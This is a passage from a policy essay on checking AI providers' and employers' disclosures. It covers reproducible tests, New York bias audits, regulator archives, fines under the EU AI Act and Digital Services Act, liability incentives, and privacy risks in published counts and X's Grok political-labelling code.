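Claims about performance are easier to test. If a provider publishes its test questions and method, anyone with ordinary access can repeat the test on the public product. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests. Tests with invented applicants can't confirm the selection rates in a bias audit, so someone has to examine the employer's records. Evaluators who work inside a company are also well placed to compare its public statements with its files.

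Earlier versions of a document are also evidence. New York employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their study because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. They recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place in a standard, machine-readable format.

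Regulators can also ask for more useful numbers. A published audit should give the count behind every percentage, the number of people left out and why, the job and software version it covers, and how many of the applicants came from the employer that posted the audit. A training summary could similarly give the amount of data from each kind of source. Readers could then recalculate the results and spot contradictions, although a provider could still invent a consistent set of numbers.

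The main protection against invented numbers is the risk of punishment. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking their duties under the AI Act. It has already used similar powers under the Digital Services Act, fining the platform X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches, one of which concerned its public database of advertisements.

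Liability can backfire if it falls mainly on those who disclose. An employer in New York that publishes a poor impact ratio gives plaintiffs evidence, which it could have avoided by deciding that the law doesn't cover it. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered employers any protection for audits they publish under a local law. Such protection would encourage disclosure, but it could also stop applicants from using the best evidence of discrimination. It may be better to ensure that employers are worse off if they stay silent or make false statements than if they honestly report a bad result. For example, employers could be required to file a signed statement of what software they use and why they think the law does or doesn't cover it.

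### When publication exposes people

Detailed counts help readers check an audit, but they can also reveal individual results. New York requires figures for each combination of race and sex, and lets auditors leave out only groups below 2% of the data. In an audit of 400 applicants, a group of eight is exactly 2%, so the auditor has to include it. If the software selected none of the eight, the published figure reveals the result for each of them.

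Some proposed improvements would increase the privacy risk. Gerchick and colleagues want audits to cover more protected characteristics than race and sex, which would create more small cells and could add sensitive traits such as disability. Keeping old audits online would let readers compare successive years, which can expose information about people in small groups. A regulator could collect the exact counts and publish a version that merges the smallest cells or adds noise to them. Readers could still check the figures for large groups.

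Releasing raw data is much riskier. Publishing a whole training dataset would let auditors answer nearly every question about its contents, but it would also republish any personal information in it, and nobody could recall the copies. Auditors can get many of the same answers by running approved code on the provider's server.

X's code shows how a request for disclosure can create a privacy problem. X can have Grok label each post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. Another setting, off by default, records how many posts of each kind a user saw, together with the user's ID. To check how accurate the labels are and what X does with them, an auditor would need a sample of labelled posts and information about who uses the logs. If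 X published the sample, it would attach Grok's guesses about political views to people who can be identified from their posts. Vetted researchers could instead examine the sample under confidentiality rules and publish only the error rates.
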